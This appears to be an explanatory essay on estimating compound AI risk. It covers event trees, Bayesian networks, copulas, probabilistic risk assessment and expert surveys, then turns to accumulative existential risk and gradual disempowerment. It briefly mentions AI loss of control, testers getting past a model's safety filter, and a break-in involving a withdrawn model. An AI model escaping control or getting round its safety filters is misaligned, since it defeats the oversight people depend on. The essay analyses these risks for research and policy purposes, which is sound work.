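Such detail will be harder to get for products that the public uses. Sidhu and colleagues point out that logging user data raises privacy concerns, and that removing names doesn't always keep users anonymous. For example, to find out why a companion chatbot harmed someone, an investigator may need months of that person's private conversations.

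## How can compound risk be estimated before it happens?

Estimating compound risk requires estimates of each harm and of how the harms affect one another. Engineers have had methods for combining such estimates for decades. But hardly anyone has measured the interactions for AI, so most figures for them are guesses, some better informed than others.

### Is compound risk more than the sum of its parts?

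Compound risk can sometimes be estimated before it happens. Suppose a bank faces two possible harms, a data leak and a wave of fraud. Each has a 1% chance of happening in a given year and would cost 100 units.

| How the harms are related | Chance of both in a year | Expected yearly loss |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 1 in 10,000 | 2 |
| Always happen together | 1 in 100 | 2 |
| A leak raises the chance of fraud to 30% | 3 in 1,000 | 2.29 |
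| The same, and suffering both costs a further 300 | 3 in 1,000 | 3.19 |

Expected loss is the average over many years. It is 2 in both of the first two rows, because averages add up whether or not the harms are related. The bank still has good reason to care which row it is in. If it holds reserves of 150, it can survive either harm but not both in one year, and that year is 100 times as likely when the harms always coincide. (It would also have fewer bad years in total, since some kind of loss would occur in 1% of years instead of 1.99%.)

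In the third row, fraud occurs in 30% of the years with a leak and 1% of the others, or 1.29% of all years, so the average loss rises too. The last row adds a failed response. For example, the fraud team may be busy with the leak, so the damage continues for months. An extra cost of 300 in 0.3% of years adds 0.9 to the average loss.

Dependence alone changes the extremes, while causal interaction also changes the average. Adding the 0.29 assumes that 1% was the chance of fraud *without* a leak. If the bank took the 1% from its own history, the figure already includes frauds that leaks caused, and adding 0.29 would count them twice, though the sum would still leave out the extra 300.

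### Event trees and Bayesian networks

An *event tree* starts from one event and branches forward. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) gives an example that starts with the public release of a model that can devise convincing phishing schemes. The tree then branches on whether criminals adapt the model for attacks, whether existing defences miss those attacks, and whether an attack reaches critical infrastructure. If each step has a made-up probability, given the steps before it, of 80%, 25% and 5% respectively, the chance of the worst branch is 0.8 × 0.25 × 0.05, or 1%.

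Each probability has to be conditional on everything earlier on its branch, which is easy to get wrong. If two safeguards each miss 10% of attacks, multiplying those rates gives 1% as the share that gets past both. But if both run on the same model, and the second misses half of the attacks that the first misses, the share is 5%.

Event trees work well when the order of events is known. They cannot represent feedback, and analysts often build them as if attackers never learn. Touzet and colleagues point out that criminals whose first 100 phishing attempts failed will design the next one differently, so assuming a fixed chance of success per attempt understates the risk of an eventual breach.

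A *Bayesian network* can handle several causes at once. It is a diagram with arrows from causes to effects, and each event has a table giving its probability for every combination of its direct causes. Take three events: a bank has weak security, it leaks data, and it suffers a wave of fraud. One arrow runs from weak security to the leak, one from weak security to the fraud, and one from the leak to the fraud. Suppose 20% of banks have weak security, and in a given year 10% of those leak data, compared with 2.5% of the rest. With invented chances of fraud, 1,000 banks would divide like this:

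| Security | Leak | Banks | Chance of fraud | Banks with fraud |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | Yes | 20 | 50% | 10 |
| Weak | No | 180 | 20% | 36 |
| Strong | Yes | 20 | 30% | 6 |
| Strong | No | 780 | 5% | 39 |

In total, 91 banks suffer fraud and 16 suffer both harms. If the harms were unrelated, only about 4 would suffer both.

An analyst can also use the network to compare remedies. If no bank leaked, 20% of the weak ones and 5% of the strong ones would still suffer fraud, or 80 banks in all, so stopping every leak would prevent 11 waves of fraud. Giving every bank strong security would prevent about 35, because weak security also leads to fraud directly. The analyst can also infer causes from effects. If a bank has suffered fraud, the chance that its security is weak rises from 20% to about 50%.

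All of this depends on the arrows. Someone who believes that fraud leads to leaks, rather than the reverse, could flip the arrow between them and fill in the tables so that every count above stayed the same. In the new network, stopping leaks would prevent no fraud. As with co-occurrence, counts alone can't show which diagram is right. Touzet and colleagues list among the method's drawbacks that the causal structure is a strong assumption and hard to validate.

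The tables also double in size with each added yes-or-no cause, so an event with ten such causes needs 1,024 probabilities. A Bayesian network can't contain a loop, so an analyst who wants to include feedback has to draw the events again for each time period.

### Copulas and hypergraphs

A *copula* describes how harms move together without any claim about causes. The analyst first works out how large each harm's yearly losses are likely to be, ignoring the other harm, and then joins the two with a formula:

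P(*X* ≤ *x* and *Y* ≤ *y*) = *C*(*F*(*x*), *G*(*y*))

*X* and *Y* are the two losses, *F*(*x*) and *G*(*y*) are the separate probabilities that *X* stays below *x* and *Y* stays below *y*, and *C* is the copula. For independent losses, *C* multiplies the two probabilities.

The choice of formula matters most for extreme losses. If two losses are independent, the chance that both reach their worst 1% in the same year is 1 in 10,000. With a correlation of 0.5, the widely used Gaussian copula puts the chance at about 13 in 10,000, while another common choice, the Student's *t* copula with four degrees of freedom, puts it at about 29 in 10,000. The two copulas differ much less in ordinary years, so it would take a long record of very bad years to find out which is right. Touzet and colleagues recommend copulas for correlated failures, such as those of several AI agents, but warn that selecting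 the right one is difficult.

A copula is a sensible tool for deciding how much money to hold in reserve for a terrible year. But it doesn't model how stopping leaks would affect fraud, so it can't help someone decide whether to spend that money on preventing them.

Ordinary network models link events in pairs and can include feedback. A *hypergraph* can also link three or more events, for effects that need all of them. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an AI system that could plan sophisticated attacks because it has advanced reasoning, detailed knowledge of cybersecurity and privileged access to a computer system. Removing any one of the three would prevent such planning. The drawback of hypergraphs is that there are more combinations to consider, since the subdomains in the MIT repository form 276 pairs but 2,024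 groups of three. Wisakanto and colleagues leave hypergraphs mostly to future research, along with standard ways to build Bayesian networks for AI.

### Probabilistic risk assessment for AI

What Wisakanto and colleagues have built so far is a spreadsheet and a procedure for filling it in. They adapted both from *probabilistic risk assessment*, which became prominent during the Apollo space programme and which nuclear engineers use to find sequences of failures that could damage a reactor's core. An engineer can look up how often a pump or a breaker fails. Nobody can take a language model apart in that way, so assessors of AI have to rely much more on judgement. They go through these steps:

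1. Choose one aspect of the system, such as an ability, an area of knowledge or a means of access. For the bank's chatbot, it could be the link to the customer database.
2. Imagine that aspect at its highest plausible level, with everything else unchanged, and write out how harm could follow. It helps to work both forwards from the system and backwards from the harm.
3. Rate the severity of the outcome on a scale of six levels, from marginal to globally catastrophic.
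4. Estimate the chance of each step given the ones before it, and combine them.
5. In more thorough assessments, look for interactions between aspects and for ways the harm could spread through society.
6. Look up the risk level, from 0 to 9, that corresponds to that severity and likelihood.

For the fourth step, suppose there is a 50% chance that the chatbot can reveal customer records, a 20% chance that somebody exploits this if it can, and a 30% chance that fraud follows if they do. Multiplying these gives a 3% chance that all three happen. The assessor records only a broad band of likelihood, to avoid false precision. The highest band runs from 1 in 10 to even odds. With bands this wide, a change from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100 would show up, but a 29% rise in the chance of fraud could easily leave the estimate in the same band.

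Tests can provide some of the inputs to an estimate. In one of Wisakanto and colleagues' examples, testers get past a model's safety filter 30% of the time, which is partial evidence for one step in a route to misuse. The other steps may have no evidence that good, and because the estimate multiplies the probabilities of all the steps, it is only as reliable as the least reliable of them.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* objects to multiplying general factors, such as capability, autonomy and access, into a universal formula for risk, because how much each factor matters depends on the route to harm. This objection mostly doesn't apply to the multiplication in the fourth step, because it covers one described route and each probability is conditional on the previous one. The 3% is not the overall chance of fraud at the bank, since fraudsters have other routes.

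### How the method treats harms that spread

For the fifth step, Wisakanto and colleagues provide a grid for checking pairs of aspects and a list of 26 *propagation operators*, which are descriptions of how harm can spread or grow. Several correspond to ideas that have already come up:

- **Accumulation:** small harms add up over time, as in aggregate harm.
- **Correlation:** a system makes related decisions for many people at once, which can turn one flaw into a common cause.
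- **Compounding:** a harm appears only when other problems occur or unusual circumstances coincide.
- **Entrainment:** using the system creates habits, roles or pressures that keep people using it.

In one example, an AI system makes biased diagnoses, and the small harms to one group of patients build up. Other healthcare providers adopt similar models, so the same patients fare badly wherever they go. Doctors change how they work to rely on these systems, and the health of the whole patient group suffers.

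The operators are useful prompts for thinking of scenarios, but they don't come with numbers. Wisakanto and colleagues expect assessors to judge the operators' strength mainly from expert opinion and comparable events. The list also mixes ways of spreading, such as correlation, with sources of harm, such as malfunction, and results, such as economic effects. Two careful assessors could describe the same cascade with quite different operators.

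A bigger problem for compound risk is that the final report rates each group of aspects, and the system as a whole, by the highest risk level found. Wisakanto and colleagues reasonably chose this so that a severe scenario wouldn't disappear into an average, but it gives a system with one scenario at level 6 the same overall result as a system with 30. A separate table counts the scenarios but doesn't show whether the 30 would tend to happen together. Compound risk affects the result only if an assessor thinks of a particular combination and enters it as its own scenario.

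Teams also keep the highest estimate that survives their discussion. This is prudent for deciding whether to release a system, but it makes the estimates a poor basis for a total, because adding them together also adds up the caution in each one.

### What experts can supply

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, asked 272 AI experts about the 24 subdomains of the MIT repository. Over three rounds between September and November 2025, the experts answered anonymously, read each other's answers and reasons, and could then revise their own (the Delphi method). For each risk within their expertise, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of severity, looking five years ahead. The top level, "catastrophic", meant harm on the scale of more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses.

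On average, the experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophe if organisations and governments carried on as they were. AI with dangerous capabilities was rated highest, at 21.5%, followed by weapons and cyberattacks at 21.0%. With pragmatic, cost-effective countermeasures, five risks stayed above 10% and none fell below 5%.

The experts rated the risks one by one. Saeri and colleagues state that they did not assess the joint probability and that catastrophic outcomes are probably correlated, so their results give no total. The range of possible totals is very wide. Take 18 risks with a 10% chance each. If they were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 85%. If they all happened together or not at all, it would be 10%. (The actual averages rule out anything below 21.5%, the figure for the highest single risk.)

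Some of the answers also cover the same events. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that an AI system helping someone make a biological weapon could belong under both dangerous capabilities and weapons. "Competitive dynamics", which the experts gave a 16.6% chance of catastrophe, refers to a race in which developers release unsafe systems. Much of the damage from a race comes from what those systems then do, which other items on the list cover. Adding up the 24 figures would therefore count some catastrophes two or three times.

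I doubt that checking the study's public data for whether experts who rated one risk highly also rated another highly would reveal interactions between the risks. It would mostly identify experts who are pessimistic about risks in general.

A better approach would be to ask conditional questions, such as how likely a collapse of trust in online information would be if a major AI-enabled cyberattack had already happened. Asking about every pair of risks in both directions would take 552 questions, and Saeri and colleagues already had to limit the detail to keep the burden on participants manageable. A dozen pairs with a plausible mechanism linking them would be a realistic start. Researchers can also check conditional answers for consistency. An expert who gives one harm a 20% chance and another a 10% chance can't consistently say that the second would be 60% likely if the first happened.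 That would put the chance of both happening at 12%, which is higher than the 10% chance of the second happening at all.

Even consistent answers may be wrong. The participants were specialists in AI risk without a proven record of forecasting, and some had put themselves forward. Saeri and colleagues cite research in which specialists often gave extreme outcomes higher probabilities than the best forecasters did. They describe their own results as broadly within an order of magnitude of estimates from forecasting platforms, so an estimate of 10% could correspond to a platform estimate of 1%. Such errors grow when probabilities are combined. If experts overstate the probability of each of two independent harms by a factor of two, their estimate of the chance of both will be four times too high.

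### Can anyone check the estimates?

Checking an interaction requires many cases in which the first harm happened, and there are rarely enough. Suppose researchers follow 100 banks for ten years. If each bank has a 1% chance of a leak per year, they can expect ten leaks. If fraud follows three of them, the best estimate of the interaction is 30%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 7% to 65%. Using the costs in the first example, the expected yearly loss could be anywhere from 2.3 to 4.6. This uncertainty remains even after a decade of good records on a fairly ordinary crime, and no interval can be calculated for harms that nobody has yet seen together.

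Readers can therefore mistake an invented figure for a finding. Somebody could take the 3.19 from the first table and write that "compounding raises expected losses by 60%", even though the whole increase comes from the 30% and the 300, which are both made up. This would be much harder to notice in a large model with a dozen such multipliers.

Official guidance offers little protection. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) observe in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* that most standards for managing AI risk were meant for narrower systems than today's general-purpose models, and they find no stable scientific consensus on these newer models.

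Defenders of explicit models reasonably reply that an analyst who adds up separate assessments has also chosen values for the interaction. The analyst has assumed that a leak doesn't affect the chance of fraud, and that suffering both harms is no worse than the sum of the two. Those values are also unmeasured, and readers can't challenge them because they aren't written down. In an explicit model, a fraud investigator can see the 30% and argue that it should be 5%. Wisakanto and colleagues require assessors to record the evidence and assumptions behind each scenario for much the same reason.

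An interaction should probably go into a model only when somebody can describe how it would work, and the result should come with a range. Otherwise, small precautionary additions can greatly inflate the estimate. If an assessor added 1% of the original total for each of the 276 pairs of subdomains, the total would almost quadruple, though no single addition would look unreasonable.

Researchers can also check one link at a time, without waiting for the whole chain of harms to occur. Apple's privacy change, for instance, provided evidence on the link between personal data and fraud. Wisakanto and colleagues suggest *hindcasting*, in which analysts give a model only the information available at some past date and compare its predictions with what happened next. This can expose a bad estimate for a common type of harm, but it is little help in estimating the risk of a catastrophe that has never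 occurred.

### Sensitivity analysis

The usual way to cope with doubtful figures is to change them and see what happens to the result. If *p* is the chance that fraud follows a leak and *c* is the extra cost of suffering both, the expected yearly loss in the first example is

1.99 + *p* + 0.01 × *p* × *c*

With *c* at 300, raising *p* from 10% to 50% raises the loss from 2.39 to 3.99. With *p* at 30%, raising *c* from 0 to 600 raises the loss from 2.29 to 4.09. Varying both together gives losses from 2.09 to 5.49, so testing one figure at a time understates the uncertainty. For models with many uncertain figures, analysts use *Monte Carlo simulation*, in which a computer picks a random value for each figure from its plausible range, calculates the result, and repeats this thousands of times. Analysts still have to supply the ranges, and Touzet and colleagues give the standard warning about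 this method, "garbage in, garbage out", meaning that poor inputs produce poor results.

A rough estimate is often enough to make a decision. Suppose a safeguard costs 0.8 units a year and stops leaks from making fraud any more likely. With *c* at 300, it pays for itself if *p* is above 21%. The bank needs to know only whether *p* is above or below 21%, not whether it is 30% or 50%. Three frauds after ten leaks are too little evidence to tell, so the bank might sensibly look at other banks' leaks before buying the safeguard.

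Sensitivity analysis helps only partly because it tests the numbers in a model, and the worst mistake may be a causal arrow that is missing or points the wrong way. Analysts can partly address this by comparing results from rival diagrams. In the network of 1,000 banks, stopping every leak prevents 11 waves of fraud if leaks lead to fraud, but none if fraud leads to leaks. Strengthening security prevents about 35 waves in both cases, so a regulator could recommend it without knowing which diagram is correct.

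## Could harms that compound add up to a catastrophe?

Compounding harms could plausibly add up to a catastrophe, but nobody has evidence for every step of a path to one. The answer also depends on how large a catastrophe has to be. The experts who rated the MIT repository's risks put the threshold at about a million deaths, and societies have recovered from wars and epidemics that killed far more. Much of the debate about AI, however, concerns an *existential catastrophe*, which would kill everyone or permanently ruin humanity's prospects.

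### One overwhelming event or many lesser ones

*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) distinguishes two ways AI could cause an existential catastrophe. *Decisive* risk is the risk of one abrupt, overwhelming event. In an example from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, a superintelligent AI with the goal of making paperclips kills everyone so that nobody can switch it off. *Accumulative* risk comes from lesser harms that gradually weaken society until a shock causes an irreversible collapse. Kasirzadeh compares this to climate change, where each emission seems minor by itself.

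The argument for accumulative risk has roughly five premises:

1. AI systems cause many harms that are serious locally but don't threaten humanity.
2. These harms spread through the economy, politics and the military, and make each other worse.
3. Over time they weaken society's ability to withstand shocks, because the damage outpaces repair.
4. Once that ability is low enough, a shock that a healthy society would survive causes many systems to fail together.
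5. Those failures also destroy the means of recovery, so the collapse is permanent.

If all five are true, AI could end civilisation even if no single AI system were powerful enough to do so.

Kasirzadeh illustrates this with a thought experiment set in 2040:

1. Fake content has made rational public debate nearly impossible. Criminals hijack household devices to attack infrastructure, and people censor themselves because of constant surveillance. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025.
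2. An AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents at once.
3. The blackouts crash financial markets that AI-driven manipulation had already destabilised.
4. Protests and riots follow. Years of disinformation have left people so distrustful that it is hard to restore order.
5. AI systems that used to make small errors make larger ones in these unusual conditions, and the failures reach healthcare and communications.
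6. Governments are too busy with their own crises to coordinate, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

The weakest part of the scenario is the cyberattack. Kasirzadeh argues that a modest disturbance could topple a weakened society, but simultaneous blackouts on three continents would be a disaster in any society. To show that the earlier harms mattered, the scenario would need to explain why a healthier world would have survived the same attack. One possible answer is that better computer security would have stopped it. The scenario also ends with the world at war, without explaining why the survivors could never rebuild.

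### When damage outpaces repair

A small model with invented numbers shows how lesser harms could make a society fragile. Let *r* be society's resilience, from 0 to 1. AI harms reduce it by a fixed amount each year, and repair restores a tenth of whatever is missing:

yearly repair = 0.1 × (1 − *r*)

If the yearly damage is 0.024, resilience settles at 0.76, where damage and repair balance. It returns to that level after a shock of any size.

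But a society with failing institutions may also be worse at fixing them. In that case repair depends on resilience too:

yearly repair = 0.1 × (1 − *r*) × *r*

Repair can now never exceed 0.025 a year, which it reaches when *r* is 0.5. If resilience falls further, repair slows down.

| Yearly damage | Resilience settles at | Shock that causes permanent decline |
|---|---|---|
| 0.016 | 0.8 | A loss of more than 0.6 |
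| 0.024 | 0.6 | A loss of more than 0.2 |
| More than 0.025 | It never settles | None needed |

Increasing the yearly damage by half, from 0.016 to 0.024, makes society vulnerable to a shock a third as large. With slightly more damage, resilience declines to zero without any shock. The danger therefore depends heavily on whether AI harms weaken society's capacity for repair. Nobody has measured resilience on a scale like this, and a single number probably can't describe it.

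### Losing influence without a disaster

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, describe how a catastrophe could happen without a shock. They argue that economies, cultures and states mostly serve people's interests today partly because people steer them by voting and choosing what to buy and, less obviously, because they need people to function. If AI can do what people do, but better or more cheaply, the second reason disappears.

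By the paper's figures, wages have made up about 60% of US output for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70%. If companies replace workers with AI, people will have less to spend, and companies will have less reason to make what people want.

Governments need citizens to pay taxes and to serve as soldiers and police, who can refuse orders. A government that taxed AI profits and used AI for security would depend on its citizens much less. Kulveit and colleagues compare such a government to states that are funded by oil revenue and can ignore their citizens. In culture, ideas that badly harm the communities that hold them tend to die out with those communities. Such ideas could last much longer if AI systems kept spreading them.

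In the milder version of this future, people are well off but no longer have much say in what happens. In the extreme version, people struggle to meet basic needs because AI-run businesses outbid them for land and energy.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that when a healthy state tries to correct a failing economy, it can shift the problem elsewhere. If the state taxes AI to support people without jobs, they keep an income but rely for it on a government that no longer needs them.

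This argument combines a common cause with a cascade. The common cause is the incentive to replace people, which affects the economy, culture and the state separately. The cascade occurs when companies use their growing wealth to influence laws and public opinion, which lets them replace more people. Strict limits on lobbying could weaken the cascade but would leave the incentive in place.

The comparison with oil states is suggestive but imperfect. Norway has large oil revenues and is still a democracy, probably in part because it was one before it found oil. Many countries would also be democracies already when AI revenue arrived. But Norwegians still work, pay taxes and staff the army, so Norway doesn't show what happens when a state no longer needs its people for these things.

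Kasirzadeh's argument is easy to confuse with this one. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025), for example, defines gradual loss of control as an accumulation of disruptions that ends when a critical event triggers a catastrophe. But the pathway it models, in which people lose their jobs to AI and lose their autonomy, has no critical event. The difference matters for prevention because backup power and emergency supplies would help in Kasirzadeh's scenario but do little to preserve people's political influence.

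### Separate evidence for every step

In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki set a demanding standard for arguing that a disaster would lead to human extinction, an irreversible collapse of civilisation, or a permanent loss of human influence. The argument has to explain how the harm begins, how it spreads, why attempts to stop it fail, and why recovery is impossible. Each step needs its own evidence. For example, evidence that a blackout can spread across a continent doesn't show that civilisation could never recover from one.

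They also separate outcomes that involve a disaster from those that don't:

P(permanent loss) = P(*C*) × (1 − *Q*) + P(permanent loss without *C*)

*C* is a civilisation-scale catastrophe, and *Q* is the chance of avoiding all three permanent outcomes if *C* happens. Sienicki and Sienicki don't estimate any of these probabilities. Suppose *C* has a 5% chance and *Q* is 98%. The chance of permanent loss through a disaster is then 0.1% (5% × 2%). If gradual loss of influence adds another 0.5%, the total is 0.6%, and an assessor who considered only disasters would miss most of the risk.

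Kasirzadeh's scenario belongs in the part of the formula with a disaster, and its main gap is that it gives no reason why *Q* would be low. Kulveit and colleagues explain permanence better. If people can no longer strike, revolt or vote effectively, they have lost the usual ways of regaining influence. But it is less certain that people would lose all of these, or that the loss would be worldwide.

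### Long chains and many routes

It is tempting to give each step a probability and multiply. If a route to catastrophe has five steps and each has a 50% chance, all five happen about 3% of the time. That sounds reassuring, but if there are ten independent routes of this kind, the chance that at least one is completed is about 27%:

1 − (1 − 0.5⁵)¹⁰ ≈ 0.27

Both figures are based on the assumption that the steps have no causes in common. Suppose instead that each step has a 90% chance of happening if institutions are weak and a 10% chance if they are strong. If nobody knows which they are and both are equally likely, each step still has a 50% chance overall. But if the first step happens, institutions are probably weak, and the chance of the second rises to 82%.

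| What the steps have in common | One route is completed | At least one of ten is completed |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3% | 27% |
| Each route depends on its own set of institutions | 30% | 97% |
| All ten routes depend on the same institutions | 30% | 50% |

A shared cause that affects several steps of a route makes that route more likely to be completed, but one that affects several routes lowers the chance that at least one is completed, because the routes tend to succeed or fail together. If the ten routes were one route described in ten ways, that chance would be only 3%.

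Early steps can also make later ones less likely. If the first step alarmed people enough to halve the chance of each later step, a route would be completed only 0.2% of the time.

The result also depends on how many steps an analyst divides a route into. If the five steps are split into ten, and each is again given a 50% chance, the probability of the same route falls from 3% to 0.1%. Conditional probabilities, as in an event tree, would avoid this, but people find it hard to judge how likely a fifth step is assuming four unlikely ones have already happened. The 3% and 27% figures are therefore unusable as estimates unless someone knows what the steps and routes have in common.

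### Wouldn't societies notice and repair slow harm?

Slow harm gives people time to react. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that the accounts by Kasirzadeh and by Kulveit and colleagues include only feedback that makes matters worse and leave out organised resistance. English textile workers smashed machines in 1811 and 1812, and rioters destroyed threshing machines in the 1830s. Recently, unions in the creative industries have gone on strike for rules on AI. Many of the workers now at risk are skilled professionals, who may be better able to organise.

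Jedlička expects AI to affect different parts of the world at different speeds, because the EU's tradition of protecting workers may help it absorb job losses. A widely believed prediction of disaster could also prevent the disaster by mobilising people against it.

These arguments do consider repair, so the charge that they leave it out is somewhat overstated. Kasirzadeh's diagram of accumulative risk shows local recoveries as a zigzag line, although the scenario doesn't explain why they fall short. Kulveit and colleagues expect some people to notice the problem and resist. But they argue that companies and countries that hold back will lose out to those that don't, and that AI could let governments predict and suppress unrest.

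Resistance can also fail. Jedlička acknowledges that the machine-breakers often had only short-lived effects, that a suppressed revolt can strengthen the existing order, and that past escapes from technological traps don't guarantee future ones. Timing matters too, and Kolt and colleagues point out that border closures work much better early in a pandemic than after the disease has spread. Early action on AI may likewise have to rely on incomplete evidence.

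The objection is strong against the idea of a smooth, worldwide decline that nobody opposes, but weaker if repair happens too slowly. Jedlička also expects resistance to cause serious, possibly violent conflict, which could itself do damage.

### Aren't local failures usually contained?

Most failures stay local because organisations have backups, other suppliers and emergency services. Even when whole civilisations collapsed in the past, humanity survived. Kasirzadeh replies that the world is now far more connected, citing COVID-19, which began in one region and soon disrupted economies everywhere. The pandemic is good evidence that harm can spread quickly but poor evidence that it would be permanent, since economies and supply chains largely recovered.

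Safeguards that share communications or infrastructure can fail together, as Sienicki and Sienicki point out. A long history of contained failures is also less reassuring if those failures were mostly independent, because many organisations now use the same few AI models.

This reply makes large disasters more plausible, but it doesn't show that any would be permanent. Containing harm locally and eventually recovering from it are separate protections, so an argument that existential catastrophe could happen has to explain why both would fail.

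### Can anyone test these scenarios?

Researchers can't run an experiment to test whether compounding harms would make civilisation collapse, and critics could object that the interactions are too complex to predict. Kasirzadeh replies that this complexity is realistic and is a reason to monitor how harms build up, and proposes simulations to refine the hypothesis. But the results of a simulation depend on its assumptions, such as how repair changes as institutions weaken in the resilience model above.

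Researchers can test some links directly. Sienicki and Sienicki suggest measuring how often people detect dangerous AI behaviour in time, how often they stop it, and how often essential services recover after a disruption. But the recovery rate after local failures, when outside help is available, doesn't show how well the world would recover if every region failed at once.

The objection is most serious if supporters of the hypothesis can make any outcome fit it. They could interpret a quiet decade as hidden damage, and a recovery as a temporary improvement within a longer decline. To avoid this, they need to say in advance what evidence would count against the hypothesis.

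### What the International AI Safety Report says

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026) reviews the evidence on general-purpose AI, with contributions from over 100 experts and an advisory panel with nominees from 29 countries, the UN, the OECD and the EU. It discusses two systemic risks: effects on the labour market, and risks to people's ability to make informed choices and act on them.

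The evidence on jobs was mixed when the report came out in February 2026. The report found no significant effect on overall employment so far, according to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities Risks and Safeguards*. Demand had fallen for easily replaced work such as translation and risen for skills such as machine-learning programming. The report also found "signs of declining demand for early-career workers" in some occupations, as quoted in The Safety Mag's *Frontier AI emerges as a new workplace hazard*. Economists disagreed about whether new jobs would make up for later losses.

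On autonomy, Computer Weekly says the report warns that relying on AI tools can weaken memory and critical thinking and encourage *automation bias*, the habit of trusting automated output too readily.

These findings suggest that the economic changes Kulveit and colleagues describe had barely begun by early 2026. The findings on autonomy are more relevant to accumulative risk. People who have lost the habit of checking AI output will be worse at noticing and repairing its errors, and in the resilience model, damage to a system's ability to repair itself is what pushes it past a tipping point.

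The report treats loss of control separately, as a kind of malfunction in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control with no clear way to regain it. It concluded that systems at the time lacked the capabilities for this. The break-in at Hugging Face five months later doesn't fit that definition, since OpenAI was able to withdraw the main model from use.

### Observations for and against accumulation

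In the resilience model, slower recovery from small shocks could be an early warning of collapse if weakened institutions are worse at repair. At a resilience of 0.8, society repairs half the damage from a small shock in about 11 years, while at 0.6 it takes about 34 years. In the version where repair doesn't depend on resilience, repairing half the damage always takes less than 7 years. These times are invented, like the rest of the model's numbers, but researchers could check whether recovery from similar shocks is getting slower.

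| Question | Would count for accumulation | Would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Does repair keep up with damage? | Services take longer to recover from outages of similar size | Recovery times stay the same or get shorter |
| Do harms in one domain worsen others? | Towns that suffer a wave of AI fraud later respond worse to emergencies than similar towns | Similar towns respond equally well |
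| Do people lose influence when the economy needs them less? | Governments that rely more on AI revenue weaken voting or protest rights | They keep or extend those rights |
| Does resistance last? | Companies evade limits on AI, or governments repeal them, as dependence grows | Strikes, elections and laws lead to lasting changes in how companies use AI |

Researchers would also need comparison groups, such as similar services that rely less on AI.

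Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking the shares of economic output that go to workers and to AI, the share of major company decisions that AI makes, and the share of popular content that it creates. These figures would measure how far AI is replacing people, but people could keep their political influence even as AI replaces them. If workers' share of output fell steadily for 20 years but voters could still raise taxes on AI companies and enforce them, that would be evidence against gradual disempowerment.
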